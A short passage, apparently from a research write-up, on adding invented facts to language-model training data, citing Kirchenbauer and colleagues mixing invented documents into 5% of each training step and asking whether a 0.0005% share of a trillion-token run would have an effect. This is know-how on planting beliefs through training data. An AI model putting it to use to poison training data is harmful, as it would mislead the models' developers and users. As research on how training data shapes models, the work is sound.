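Adding invented facts during the original training would avoid the difference, but it is expensive for large models. Kirchenbauer and colleagues made invented documents 5% of the samples in each training step. They leave open whether such facts would have a measurable effect at 0.0005% in a trillion-token training run.
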